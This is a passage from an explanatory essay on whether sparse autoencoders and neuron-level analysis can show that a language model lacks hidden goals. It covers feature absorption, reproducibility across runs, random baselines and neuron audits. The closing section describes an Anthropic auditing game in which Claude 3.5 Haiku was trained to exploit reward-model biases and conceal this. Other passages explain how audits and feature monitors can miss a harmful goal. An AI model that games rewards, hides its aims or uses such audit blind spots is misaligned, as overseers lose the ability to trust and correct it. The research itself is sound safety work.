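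They also found that the unstable features, taken as a group, span much the same region of activation space in every run. Similarly, two pairs of perpendicular axes drawn at different angles on a sheet of paper can both describe every point on it. So when a feature fails to reappear, its information may still be present, spread over other features. This is little help to an auditor who reads labels, because each label describes only one feature.

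To make features more reproducible, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE, and its features were more reproducible. But this selection is a problem for arguing that a concept is absent, because features that reappear in every run tend to be common ones. The procedure would discard a feature for a rare danger that only some runs learn.

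Other repeats give very different numbers. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia 70M. When the SAEs could use 64 features per token, 64 per cent of the features had a match in both other runs. With 256 features per token, only 3 per cent did. In that setting, nearly four-fifths of the features were rarely or never active, but even among the rest only about 16 per cent were stable. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that fewer than 4 per cent of features had a unique match between seeds for Gemma 3 and Llama models.

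The models, dictionary sizes and matching rules all differ, so no single overlap percentage applies to all SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. SAEs with a sparsity penalty were more stable than those that keep a fixed number of features per token. Anthropic used the penalty for Claude 3 Sonnet, which may have made those dictionaries more stable, but they were also 8 to 250 times the size of the one for Llama. This instability doesn't affect a model's own neurons, which are the same for everyone who studies the model.

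Lim and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict which features are stable, using six statistics computed for each feature from a single run. Given one stable and one unstable feature, it ranked them correctly about 87 per cent of the time, against 61 per cent for a ranking by how often each feature is active. The most predictive statistic was whether a feature had close neighbours in its own dictionary. Features that did tended to be stable, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. An auditor could use the classifier to decide which features to trust, but it gives no information about features that the run never found.

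Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that a dictionary has found the right features either. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples of activations from Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. With 5 million activations, one type of SAE came close to the reference in reconstruction, but only 2 per cent of its features passed a strict matching test like the one Paulo and Belrose used. With 50 million, 29 per cent passed. Ghosh and colleagues prove that more data will eventually lead to the same dictionary, but only on certain assumptions. One of these, which the experiments with seeds call into question, is that a single dictionary is best for the training objective, apart from the order of its features.

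### Dictionaries of different sizes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier hope that a sufficiently large SAE would find a model's "canonical" units, a unique and complete list of features that cannot be split further. They used eight dictionaries for GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

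In one experiment, researchers added single features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the change in reconstruction error. If the error fell, the feature supplied information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it rose, the smaller dictionary already had that information and the added feature duplicated it. In the dictionary with 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in the one with 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". The nearest features in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3 to it, and the smaller dictionary's error was about 30 per cent higher on text where the feature was active.

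The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete, as one would expect. A larger dictionary added missing features, but some of its features combined several from the smaller one, like the hypothetical "red circle" entry. The sparsity penalty encourages such combinations because it is lower for one active feature than for two.

Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first to see what the combinations contained. The second SAE treated 49,152 features as data and described each with an average of four entries from a new dictionary of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with E. The researchers tested such breakdowns by giving a language model the descriptions of a feature's parts and asking it to pick the feature from five candidates. The model was right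 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

So whether Einstein has a feature of his own depends on the size of the dictionary. A harmful goal could likewise be a single entry in one dictionary and a combination of ordinary-looking entries in another. If an auditor finds no entry for the goal, the reason could be the dictionary's size rather than the goal's absence from the model.

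Leask and colleagues studied only two small models and no dictionary on the scale of the Sonnet map. Their second SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder vectors, so the listed parts of the Einstein feature do not fully account for it. They did not rule out that canonical units exist and that another method could find them.

### Recovering features that are known in advance

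Researchers can test completeness directly on artificial data, because they choose the true features themselves. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. They built each artificial activation by adding up about 20 of these directions at varying strengths. Then they trained four modern types of SAE on these activations, configuring each with the correct number of features and the correct average number active at once.

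When every feature was equally common, three of the four types explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the features. One recovered 3 out of 3,200. The fourth, TopK, which follows the same rule as OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4, recovered 99.9 per cent of the features.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four types now explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others only 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most common. This agrees with the coverage test on Claude 3 Sonnet, where rare concepts were the ones that lacked features. It also shows that a reconstruction score is a poor measure of completeness, since recovery rates differed widely at the same score.

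The artificial task may be harder than the real one. It has 20 active features for 100 dimensions, whereas the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B used 80 to 320 for 2,304 dimensions, so real features probably interfere with one another less. But the artificial data satisfied the superposition hypothesis exactly, and a real model's activations may not.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

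In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) examined the reconstruction error of existing dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 to find out whether it is only noise.

Engels and colleagues recorded about 247,000 activations and subtracted the SAE's reconstruction from each to get an error vector. They then tried to predict that vector from the activation with a linear map, which gives each number in the error as a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. If the error had been unstructured noise, the map would have failed on activations it had not been fitted to. It typically predicted about half of the error's variance, with a range of 15 to 72 per cent. The size of the error was easier to predict, often with more than 90 per cent of its variance explained. After checking that the map was not merely undoing shrinkage, they concluded that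 SAEs mostly fail to learn some large regions of activation space.

The researchers expect the predictable part of the reconstruction error to include features that a bigger dictionary would learn. The unpredictable part seems to be different. In the middle layers they studied, it stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew by several orders of magnitude, when the number of active features per token was held fixed. When they trained a new SAE on each part, the one trained on the unpredictable part had less accurate reconstructions and less interpretable features than the other. The unpredictable part still matters to the language model, because leaving it out raised the prediction loss in proportion to its size.

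This may explain the floor that Gao and colleagues found in the error on GPT-4, and it is further evidence that researchers can't complete the list by making the dictionary larger. Engels and colleagues also found that large dictionaries mostly fail on the same passages as small ones. An auditor can find where a dictionary does badly by measuring the error on each token, but can't tell from the size of the error what the model was representing there.

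### A feature that is silent on the word "short"

A feature that is in the dictionary and seems correctly labelled can still fail to activate on particular words that fit its label. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) showed this with an easily checked property, the first letter of a word.

The experiments used Gemma 2 2B and the dictionaries Google DeepMind had released for it. One feature looked like a detector for words that start with S. It was active on nearly all the S words tested in a sample prompt, but not on "short". The model could still name the first letter of "short", and an ordinary linear probe could read the letter from the activation. A feature for the word "short" in its various forms was active instead.

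The researchers switched off the active features one at a time to find out which one supplied the letter. The "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for S over other letters. When they removed the component of its vector along the probe's direction for "starts with S" and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. The "short" feature was supplying the first-letter information in place of the general "starts with S" feature. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

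It follows from the sparsity penalty. Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. If both concepts are present at strength 1, the activation is $p + c$. With a separate entry for each, both are active and the penalty is $2\lambda$. If the entry for "short" points along $p + c$ instead, it can rebuild the activation alone. Its penalty is its strength times its length:

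$$\lambda \lVert p + c \rVert = \sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$$

The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so training favours the one with the lower sparsity penalty. The general feature works as before on every other S word. Training similarly favours absorption in an SAE that limits the number of active features, since absorption allows another feature to be active.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features in 50 dimensions. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, the entry for the more general feature stopped responding to cases where both were present.

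Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE tested, including hundreds of released ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measure counts only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominates, so it probably undercounts absorption.

Absorption undermines the premise that labels are right, because a label can fit every passage on which a feature is active and still be wrong about when the feature is inactive. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for deception and another for insurance fraud. The deception feature might be inactive whenever the insurance fraud feature is active, and someone reading the top passages for the insurance fraud feature would see only insurance. To catch such cases, an auditor would have to know every specific feature that had absorbed part of the general one.

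Later work has reduced absorption but not eliminated it. In notes from 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, wrote that the Matryoshka method, which helps to keep broad concepts whole, seems to have made substantial progress. More training data does not reliably reduce absorption. Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on 1 to 10 per cent of the activations often showed less of it than the reference SAE trained on all of them. In the artificial test by Korznikov and colleagues, Matryoshka was among the SAE types that recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, but the data had no hierarchy of general and specific features, so the test could not measure the method's main strength.

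### What the Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to

There is also a dispute about what it means when a feature is active. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a blog post published shortly after the Sonnet map, argues that the name of the map's most famous feature, "Golden Gate Bridge", fits only a minority of the passages that activate it. From Anthropic's chart, the author estimated that at least 90 per cent of the feature's activations are weak. According to grades given by Claude 3 Opus, a typical passage that activates the feature has nothing to do with the bridge.

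The usual defence is that strong activations matter most, which fits how Anthropic tested its labels. An activation ten times as strong adds ten times as much to the reconstruction, and the feature's strong activations do correspond to the bridge.

This is a good reason to keep the name, but it doesn't make weak activations negligible. If a feature has 90 activations of strength 1 for every 10 of strength 10, the weak ones make up 47 per cent of its total activation. In the Kobe Bryant experiment, a feature's strength was also a poor predictor of its effect on the answer.

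The dispute matters more for monitoring a model than for naming its features. In the post's example, a developer wants to shut down an AI when its code-error feature is active. The feature is often weakly active on correct code, so the developer would have to set a threshold, and would then miss real errors that activate it only weakly. The post also proposes a simple check of the bridge feature, which is to collect every passage that contains the words "Golden Gate Bridge" and count how often the feature is inactive. This would measure the feature's sensitivity, which matters more for an argument that a concept is absent.

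The same author checked whether Anthropic's dictionaries were consistent with each other, and found related features in the largest dictionary for only 7 of 22 safety-related features in the smallest. The 15 with no match included political revolution, betrayal and phishing. The author compared descriptions by eye, and some of the matches are loose. The count of matches may also be too low if the author searched only the features that Anthropic had described, since people had examined few of the largest dictionary's 34 million features.

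### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

A high interpretability score would be poor evidence for a label if a network with random weights could also produce one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained SAEs on the original models and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers. As a further control, they gave a trained model random vectors in place of its tokens, with a new vector each time a token occurred.

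The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a language model explain them. They then gave the same model passages with some words marked and asked it to judge, from the explanation, whether the feature was active on the marked words. In the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones. Only the control with random token vectors scored near chance. Several measures of reconstruction also did not distinguish trained networks from random ones.

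The likely reason is that text already has the structure an SAE is designed to find. A word such as "serendipitous" is rare, and even a random network maps it to a recognisable vector. A feature that responds only to that word is easy to explain and predict, although the network has learned nothing about the word's meaning.

Defenders of SAEs can point out that this is a fault of the score. Heap and colleagues found that another measure, how widely each feature's activity is spread over different words, does separate the networks. The spread increased from layer to layer in trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts, but stayed low in random networks. Heap and colleagues accept that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation. Bricken and colleagues also found that the original kind of score separated trained from random one-layer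 models, and Heap and colleagues saw a clearer gap in their own smallest models. Steering provides another kind of evidence, since no feature of a random network could make the network write coherently about a bridge.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE and kept the trained language model. In one version, they fixed the decoder vectors at random values. In another, they fixed the encoder, and in a third, they let the decoder vectors move but kept each within a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point. They report these scores for their random baselines and for fully trained SAEs:

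| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one attribute by editing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The third version is only partly random. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that point, so it can still learn a lot in training. But if an SAE with this constraint scores almost as well as a normal one, a high score doesn't prove that the normal one has found the model's own features. A developer who cites a high average score as proof that the labels are right would need to show how much better it is than a random baseline.

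### Detecting harmful intent

To test whether SAEs find the concepts a model really uses, Smith and colleagues compared detectors built from a few SAE features with ordinary probes. They reasoned that if SAEs do find those concepts, the detectors should do better, at least on unfamiliar inputs. The results contributed to the team's decision to put less effort into SAEs.

The detectors had to recognise prompts in which a user asks for something harmful, including prompts with jailbreaks. The researchers trained them on 4,046 prompts, using the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The test set also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous instruction in capital letters. A score of 1 means that a detector ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless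 one, and 0.5 is chance.

The linear probe, which uses all the numbers in an activation, scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training prompts. A combination of about 20 features fit them and did well on new prompts of the familiar kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set. Smith and colleagues had predicted the reverse.

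The researchers suspected that the dictionary performed poorly because its training data contained no real conversations. Training it further on chat data closed only about half the gap. They then trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations. The probe's score fell by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts but by almost 0.05 on unfamiliar ones, so the reconstructions had lost some of the relevant information.

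This result bears on the assumption that a harmful goal would have its own feature. Gemma's activations contain a direction that identifies harmful intent in a user almost perfectly, but the dictionary has no single feature for harmful intent. Smith and colleagues could not tell whether the model builds the concept from many others or the SAE failed to learn it. Either way, someone who searched the dictionary for one "harmful intent" feature would have underestimated how much information about users the model's activations contain. A harmful goal of the model's own could be just as hard to find.

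SAEs need no labels, but the probe in this comparison was trained on thousands of labelled examples, which nobody has for a goal they don't know about. The comparison therefore does not show that probes could make up for what SAEs miss in an argument that a model has no misaligned concepts.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) found similar results in a broader comparison that tested SAE-based probes on many datasets. The SAE probes won on some of them, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve performance. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers, who say they had wanted SAEs to win, report that promising results for SAEs repeatedly vanished once they found a strong alternative for comparison.

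Dictionaries have also helped in some cases. Kantamneni and Engels list earlier studies in which researchers used SAE features to remove bias from a classifier, find misaligned features in a model that scores answers, and stop a model from writing a certain code pattern. Each is a single example, and the comparisons with other methods vary in rigour. All three uses require only that the dictionary contain some useful features, a far weaker condition than completeness.

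An SAE helped Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their own data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a detector could have scored well by checking the punctuation. They corrected the data before training the final probes, so the linear probe that outperformed the SAE was trained on data the SAE had helped to correct. They thought they might never have noticed the error without the SAE, although Kantamneni and Engels found similar faults by reading the texts to which an ordinary probe responded most strongly.

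## Studies that read the model's own neurons instead

An SAE has to estimate which features a model uses, and nobody can count the ones it misses. The number of neurons in a model's MLP layers, however, is fixed by the model's design, and everything an MLP layer adds to the residual stream comes from those neurons. If each neuron had a clear meaning, an auditor would start with a complete list of MLP neurons and would only have to understand what each one means and how they combine. Most researchers gave up on this approach because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, but several studies from 2026 suggest that they gave up too early.

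In most current models, a neuron takes two weighted sums of the numbers in the stream and multiplies them after passing one through a non-linear function:

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u$$

Here $g$ (the gate) and $u$ are the two sums. SiLU is a smooth version of the ReLU, close to zero when $g$ is well below zero and close to $g$ when $g$ is large. The neuron then adds $h$ times its own fixed vector $w$ to the stream. When $g$ is positive, $h$ has the same sign as $u$, so the neuron can push the stream either along $w$ or in the opposite direction. These two directions, called the neuron's poles, can have different meanings, so they need separate labels.

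### A grammar circuit of about 200 neurons

One reason for preferring SAE features was that a behaviour seemed to depend on far fewer features than neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences in which a verb has to agree with its subject. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". The researchers estimated each neuron's effect on this preference and took those with the largest effects as the circuit. They then fixed all the other neurons at their average activity and measured how much of the preference survived:

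$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

In this formula, $m$ is the model's preference for the right verb, $M$ is the whole model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit working normally, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron fixed at its average. A perfect circuit scores 1. If the researchers instead fix only the circuit's neurons at their averages, the score should fall to 0.

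A circuit of about 200 neurons scored close to perfect on both tests, which made it as compact as one built from SAE features. The circuit uses fewer than one in 2,000 of the nearly 459,000 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B.

Earlier comparisons used the numbers in an MLP layer's output vector, which partly explains why they favoured SAEs. Those numbers belong to the residual stream, where no single number has a special meaning. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. A more accurate way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

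They also repeated the experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, they found small groups of neurons that mapped a city to its state, and steering these groups changed the answer. They did not have to train a transcoder or add back an unexplained error, and that error was a serious weakness of the Haiku graphs.

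A small circuit can still be hard to interpret, since 200 neurons that each had ten unrelated functions could pass the same tests. Arora and colleagues also knew which behaviour they were looking for and could measure it on every sentence, whereas an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no such measurement.

### The dispute over superposition

Nick Cammarata makes the broader case for neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a long informal essay from October 2026. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped produce the classic evidence for superposition. He now thinks that he and others misread that evidence.

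That evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. One of its neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, Cammarata now believes that the neuron detects a V shape common to both. He and Olah found another example in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car in a combination of unrelated neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata has since concluded that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

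He also retrained the network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 per cent of those in the retrained network's last layer were. If a shortage of neurons had forced unrelated concepts together, a network of the same size should have stayed hard to interpret. When he trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, single neurons in the smaller ones responded to many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds.

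This is good evidence against the old explanation of InceptionV1 but weaker evidence about language models, because a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories may need far fewer concepts than one that predicts all kinds of text. For language models, Cammarata relies on a pattern he calls recursive generalisation, in which the range of things a neuron responds to grows in small, sensible steps during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy", so someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it responded to unrelated things.

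Neurons could be free of superposition even if the residual stream is not. Linsefors (2026) argues for this combination in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and partly because the stream needs compression much more. The second reason is supported by the sizes in Qwen3-32B, an open model that Cammarata studied. Its stream has 5,120 dimensions, and each of its 64 layers has 25,600 neurons that write to the stream. At most 5,120 of their output vectors can be mutually perpendicular, so even the neurons of a single layer must write along overlapping directions.

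Cammarata's findings suggest that a layer's neurons, where it computes, may be easier to interpret than the residual stream, where it stores its results. They do not show that the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 were unnecessary, because those SAEs were trained on the residual stream.

### What the audits of neurons found

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7 per cent have two related functions, and about 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Neurons cannot have changed that much in three years, and he attributes much of the difference to better tools as well as to newer models.

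He warns against relying on the exact figures, which he included because early reviewers wanted at least a rough number. They depend on what counts as one job and on how many of the weaker activations are included. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some of its other activations seemed unrelated, but often the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat", which the automated tool missed because it looked only at the text before each activation. In the sets he examined more closely, about 97 per cent of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were counted, but he describes these samples as relatively small.

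In November, Goodfire published a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons called experts. The researchers traced what activated each neuron and how later parts of the model used its output, then grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

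AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A second model used the description to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text, with 95 per cent accuracy.
- A simulation based on the description replaced the neuron's strong activations and recovered 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired after switching the neuron off.
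- An agent used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The last test is the most impressive, because a description that only summarised known passages would be unlikely to pass it. The first is easier than it sounds, since even a vague description is enough to distinguish passages about Colorado from random text. A fairer test of the description's boundaries would use passages that nearly fit it.

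These descriptions mainly cover strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are in the top or bottom 3 per cent of their range. When they removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' activations on each token, the model's average prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. As in the test of GPT-4 on reconstructed activations, a rare behaviour could disappear with little effect on this average.

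### What a neuron contributes

A neuron that responds to unrelated texts may still have the same effect on the model's output in all of them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), both at Anthropic, therefore looked at what each neuron adds to the stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B activates on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. An automated description based on the texts that activate the neuron does not mention the name.

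Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because it doesn't rule out a neuron contributing unrelated concepts at different times. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. An auditor could therefore interpret neuron outputs from different layers in much the same way.

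Third, they found that they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but that these neurons generally represented related concepts. Each fact was spread across many neurons, but its parts were still readable. A goal might be spread out in the same way, and the auditor would then have to recognise it from its parts without knowing beforehand what goal they formed.

In the companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap test whether neurons are useful for safety work. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, neurons worked about as well as trained methods. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity.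 Most of the forgetting methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and reading neurons helped to show that something was still present after the models' behaviour had suggested it was gone.

### Between 65,000 and 131,000 unexplained units

Qwen3-32B has 64 × 25,600 = 1,638,400 neurons, and so 3,276,800 poles. If Cammarata's estimates hold for the whole model, they divide up as follows:

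| Description | Share | Number of poles |
|---|---|---|
| One main job | about 90% | 2.9 million |
| Two related jobs | about 7% | 229,000 |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% | 65,000–131,000 |

Working with neurons has an advantage over using an incomplete SAE dictionary, which leaves out an unknown number of features that nobody can identify. The auditor would know the layer and index of every unexplained neuron and could record when each is active, switch it off or study it further.

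But 65,000 units are more than enough to hold something important, since the grammar circuit in Llama needed only about 200 neurons. The unexplained poles are also probably not a random selection. Some may be hard to understand because they do something people have no word for, or because they are active only in situations missing from the audit's texts.

The estimates also come from samples, which can estimate an average well but can easily miss something rare. If a harmful goal depended on 100 of the model's neurons, an audit of 10,000 neurons chosen at random would have a 54 per cent chance of including none of them. To argue from its neurons that a model has no such goal, a developer would have to examine every neuron. That is a large task, but its size is known and AI agents could do much of it.

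Monitoring the model while it runs would be harder, because a model uses so many neurons at once. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep loss from rising by more than 2.9 per cent, a figure taken from Goodfire. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 between the smallest model and the largest, while the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku used an average of 235 features per token, though with substantial error.

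In the Qwen3 family, the 14-billion-parameter model needed about 187,000 neurons per token. If 2 to 4 per cent of their activations were unexplained, there would be between 3,700 and 7,500 unexplained activations on every token, too many for a monitor to treat each one as an alarm.

The same study questions how far Goodfire's sparsity figure applies. When Goodfire's rule also covers a shared expert that is active on every token, which Tigges and colleagues had left alone, the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons, not 8 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens, but inneratom-ai had not yet checked this on the model that Goodfire used. It also has yet to run its test of the 90 per cent estimate, so its objection so far is about how many neurons a model uses, not whether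 their labels are right.

### Untested texts, attention and combinations

A model has the same neurons whatever text it reads, but their labels depend on the text used to produce them. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used, and suggests harder ones, including gibberish, jailbreaks, patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself, and documents that developers emphasise in training, such as constitutions. A label that fits ordinary web text might fail on any of these. testingthewaters also proposes that an explanation should predict a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would. Goodfire's tests instead measure how well a description predicts a neuron's activity.

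The counts also leave out attention. In Qwen3-32B, attention layers hold about a fifth of the weights outside the tables that convert between tokens and vectors. These layers have no neurons in this sense, because no non-linear function acts separately on each number they carry, so they have no ready-made list of units to label. Arora and colleagues let the attention layers run normally while they fixed neurons at their average values. A plan that lasted through a long conversation would depend on what attention carried forward from earlier tokens. An auditor who read only neurons would see the plan's effects at each token but not how the model connected them.

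Reactions to Cammarata's essay ranged from great enthusiasm to dismissal. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch, according to the summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Nanda found it interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture significantly. Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, put the share of the best models' inner workings that anyone understands at below 0.01 per cent. That figure can be compatible with an estimate that 90 per cent of neuron poles have one main job, because knowing what each part does is not enough to know what the parts do together. Cammarata said that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

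Combinations of neurons matter a great deal when looking for hidden goals. The "John" neuron has a good label, but whether the model is discussing scripture or helping someone crack passwords depends on which other neurons are active. Qwen3-32B has about 1.3 trillion pairs of neurons, about 1/400 as many as the pairs in a dictionary of 34 million features, but still far too many to inspect. A goal could also involve hundreds of neurons rather than two.

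*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows that the effect of combining directions in activation space does not always follow from their individual labels. Hewitt trained two steering vectors that each made a language model perform a different task, but adding them together made it perform a third, unrelated one. In another experiment, a single vector produced four different behaviours at four different strengths. Hewitt built these vectors deliberately, and they are not neurons, so the experiments do not show that ordinary training produces such combinations. But they show that a language model can respond to a sum in a way nobody would predict from its parts, so an auditor would have to test important combinations directly, even with a correct label for every neuron.

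## Experiments with goals planted in advance

When an audit of an ordinary model finds nothing, nobody can tell whether it missed something, because nobody knows what goals the model has. Researchers therefore plant a goal or habit in a model through training, then ask people or AI agents to find it without telling them what it is. They call these models "model organisms", after the laboratory animals that biologists study. As Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains, a planted behaviour gives researchers a known answer against which to measure how much an audit finds. If they also include harmless models, they can count false alarms. Many of the planted properties are habits, such as flattering the user, and only a few resemble a goal that a model pursues across situations.

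### A model that pleases its graders

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of this kind at Anthropic and described it in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from reward models, the automatic graders that score a chatbot's answers during training. Reward models have biases, and a chatbot that learns them can get high scores without being more helpful.

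The researchers first continued the model's training on invented documents about 52 such biases in reward models, including preferences for film recommendations, numbers with needless decimal places and chocolate in recipes. They then trained the model to exploit most of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. Hiding this also served the planted goal, because one of the invented biases was that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit to flaws in training.

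The second stage left out five biases, so the model had read about these but had never been rewarded for exploiting them. It still exploited them, which is good evidence that it had learned a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly, and not just a list of habits.

Four teams then had up to three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three had access to its weights, activations and training data, and all three identified the aim within 90 minutes. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies, and it failed. Between them, the successful teams used SAE features, unusual prompts and searches of the training data.

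The game doesn't show how much the SAE contributed, because the teams that could look inside the model also had the training data, which described the biases in plain English. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that the SAE in the original interpretability audit had been trained on the invented documents. This gave it a much better chance of learning features for the biases than an SAE trained on ordinary text.

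Anthropic later gave the same task to AI agents, which can repeat it many times without remembering the answer. An agent with chat, interpretability and data-analysis tools succeeded in 13 per cent of attempts. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. Interpretability and semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning, were the key tools. The agents may do worse on a new task, because Anthropic had also used this one to develop them.

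According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, agents without the training data almost never found the cause using conversation or SAE tools, but found it in 12 per cent of runs using natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. So the SAE features seem to have helped mainly by leading auditors to documents that spelled out the goal. A goal that arose by accident would probably have no such documents.

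Simple prompts could also have given an auditor a clue. When Marks and colleagues had the model write the user's side of a conversation, 1.2 per cent of the samples revealed something about the biases, compared with 11.4 per cent when they had it complete a text about an assistant's odd behaviour. At the higher rate, ten samples would have about a 70 per cent chance of including at least one clue, though the auditor would still have to think of the prompt and recognise the clue.

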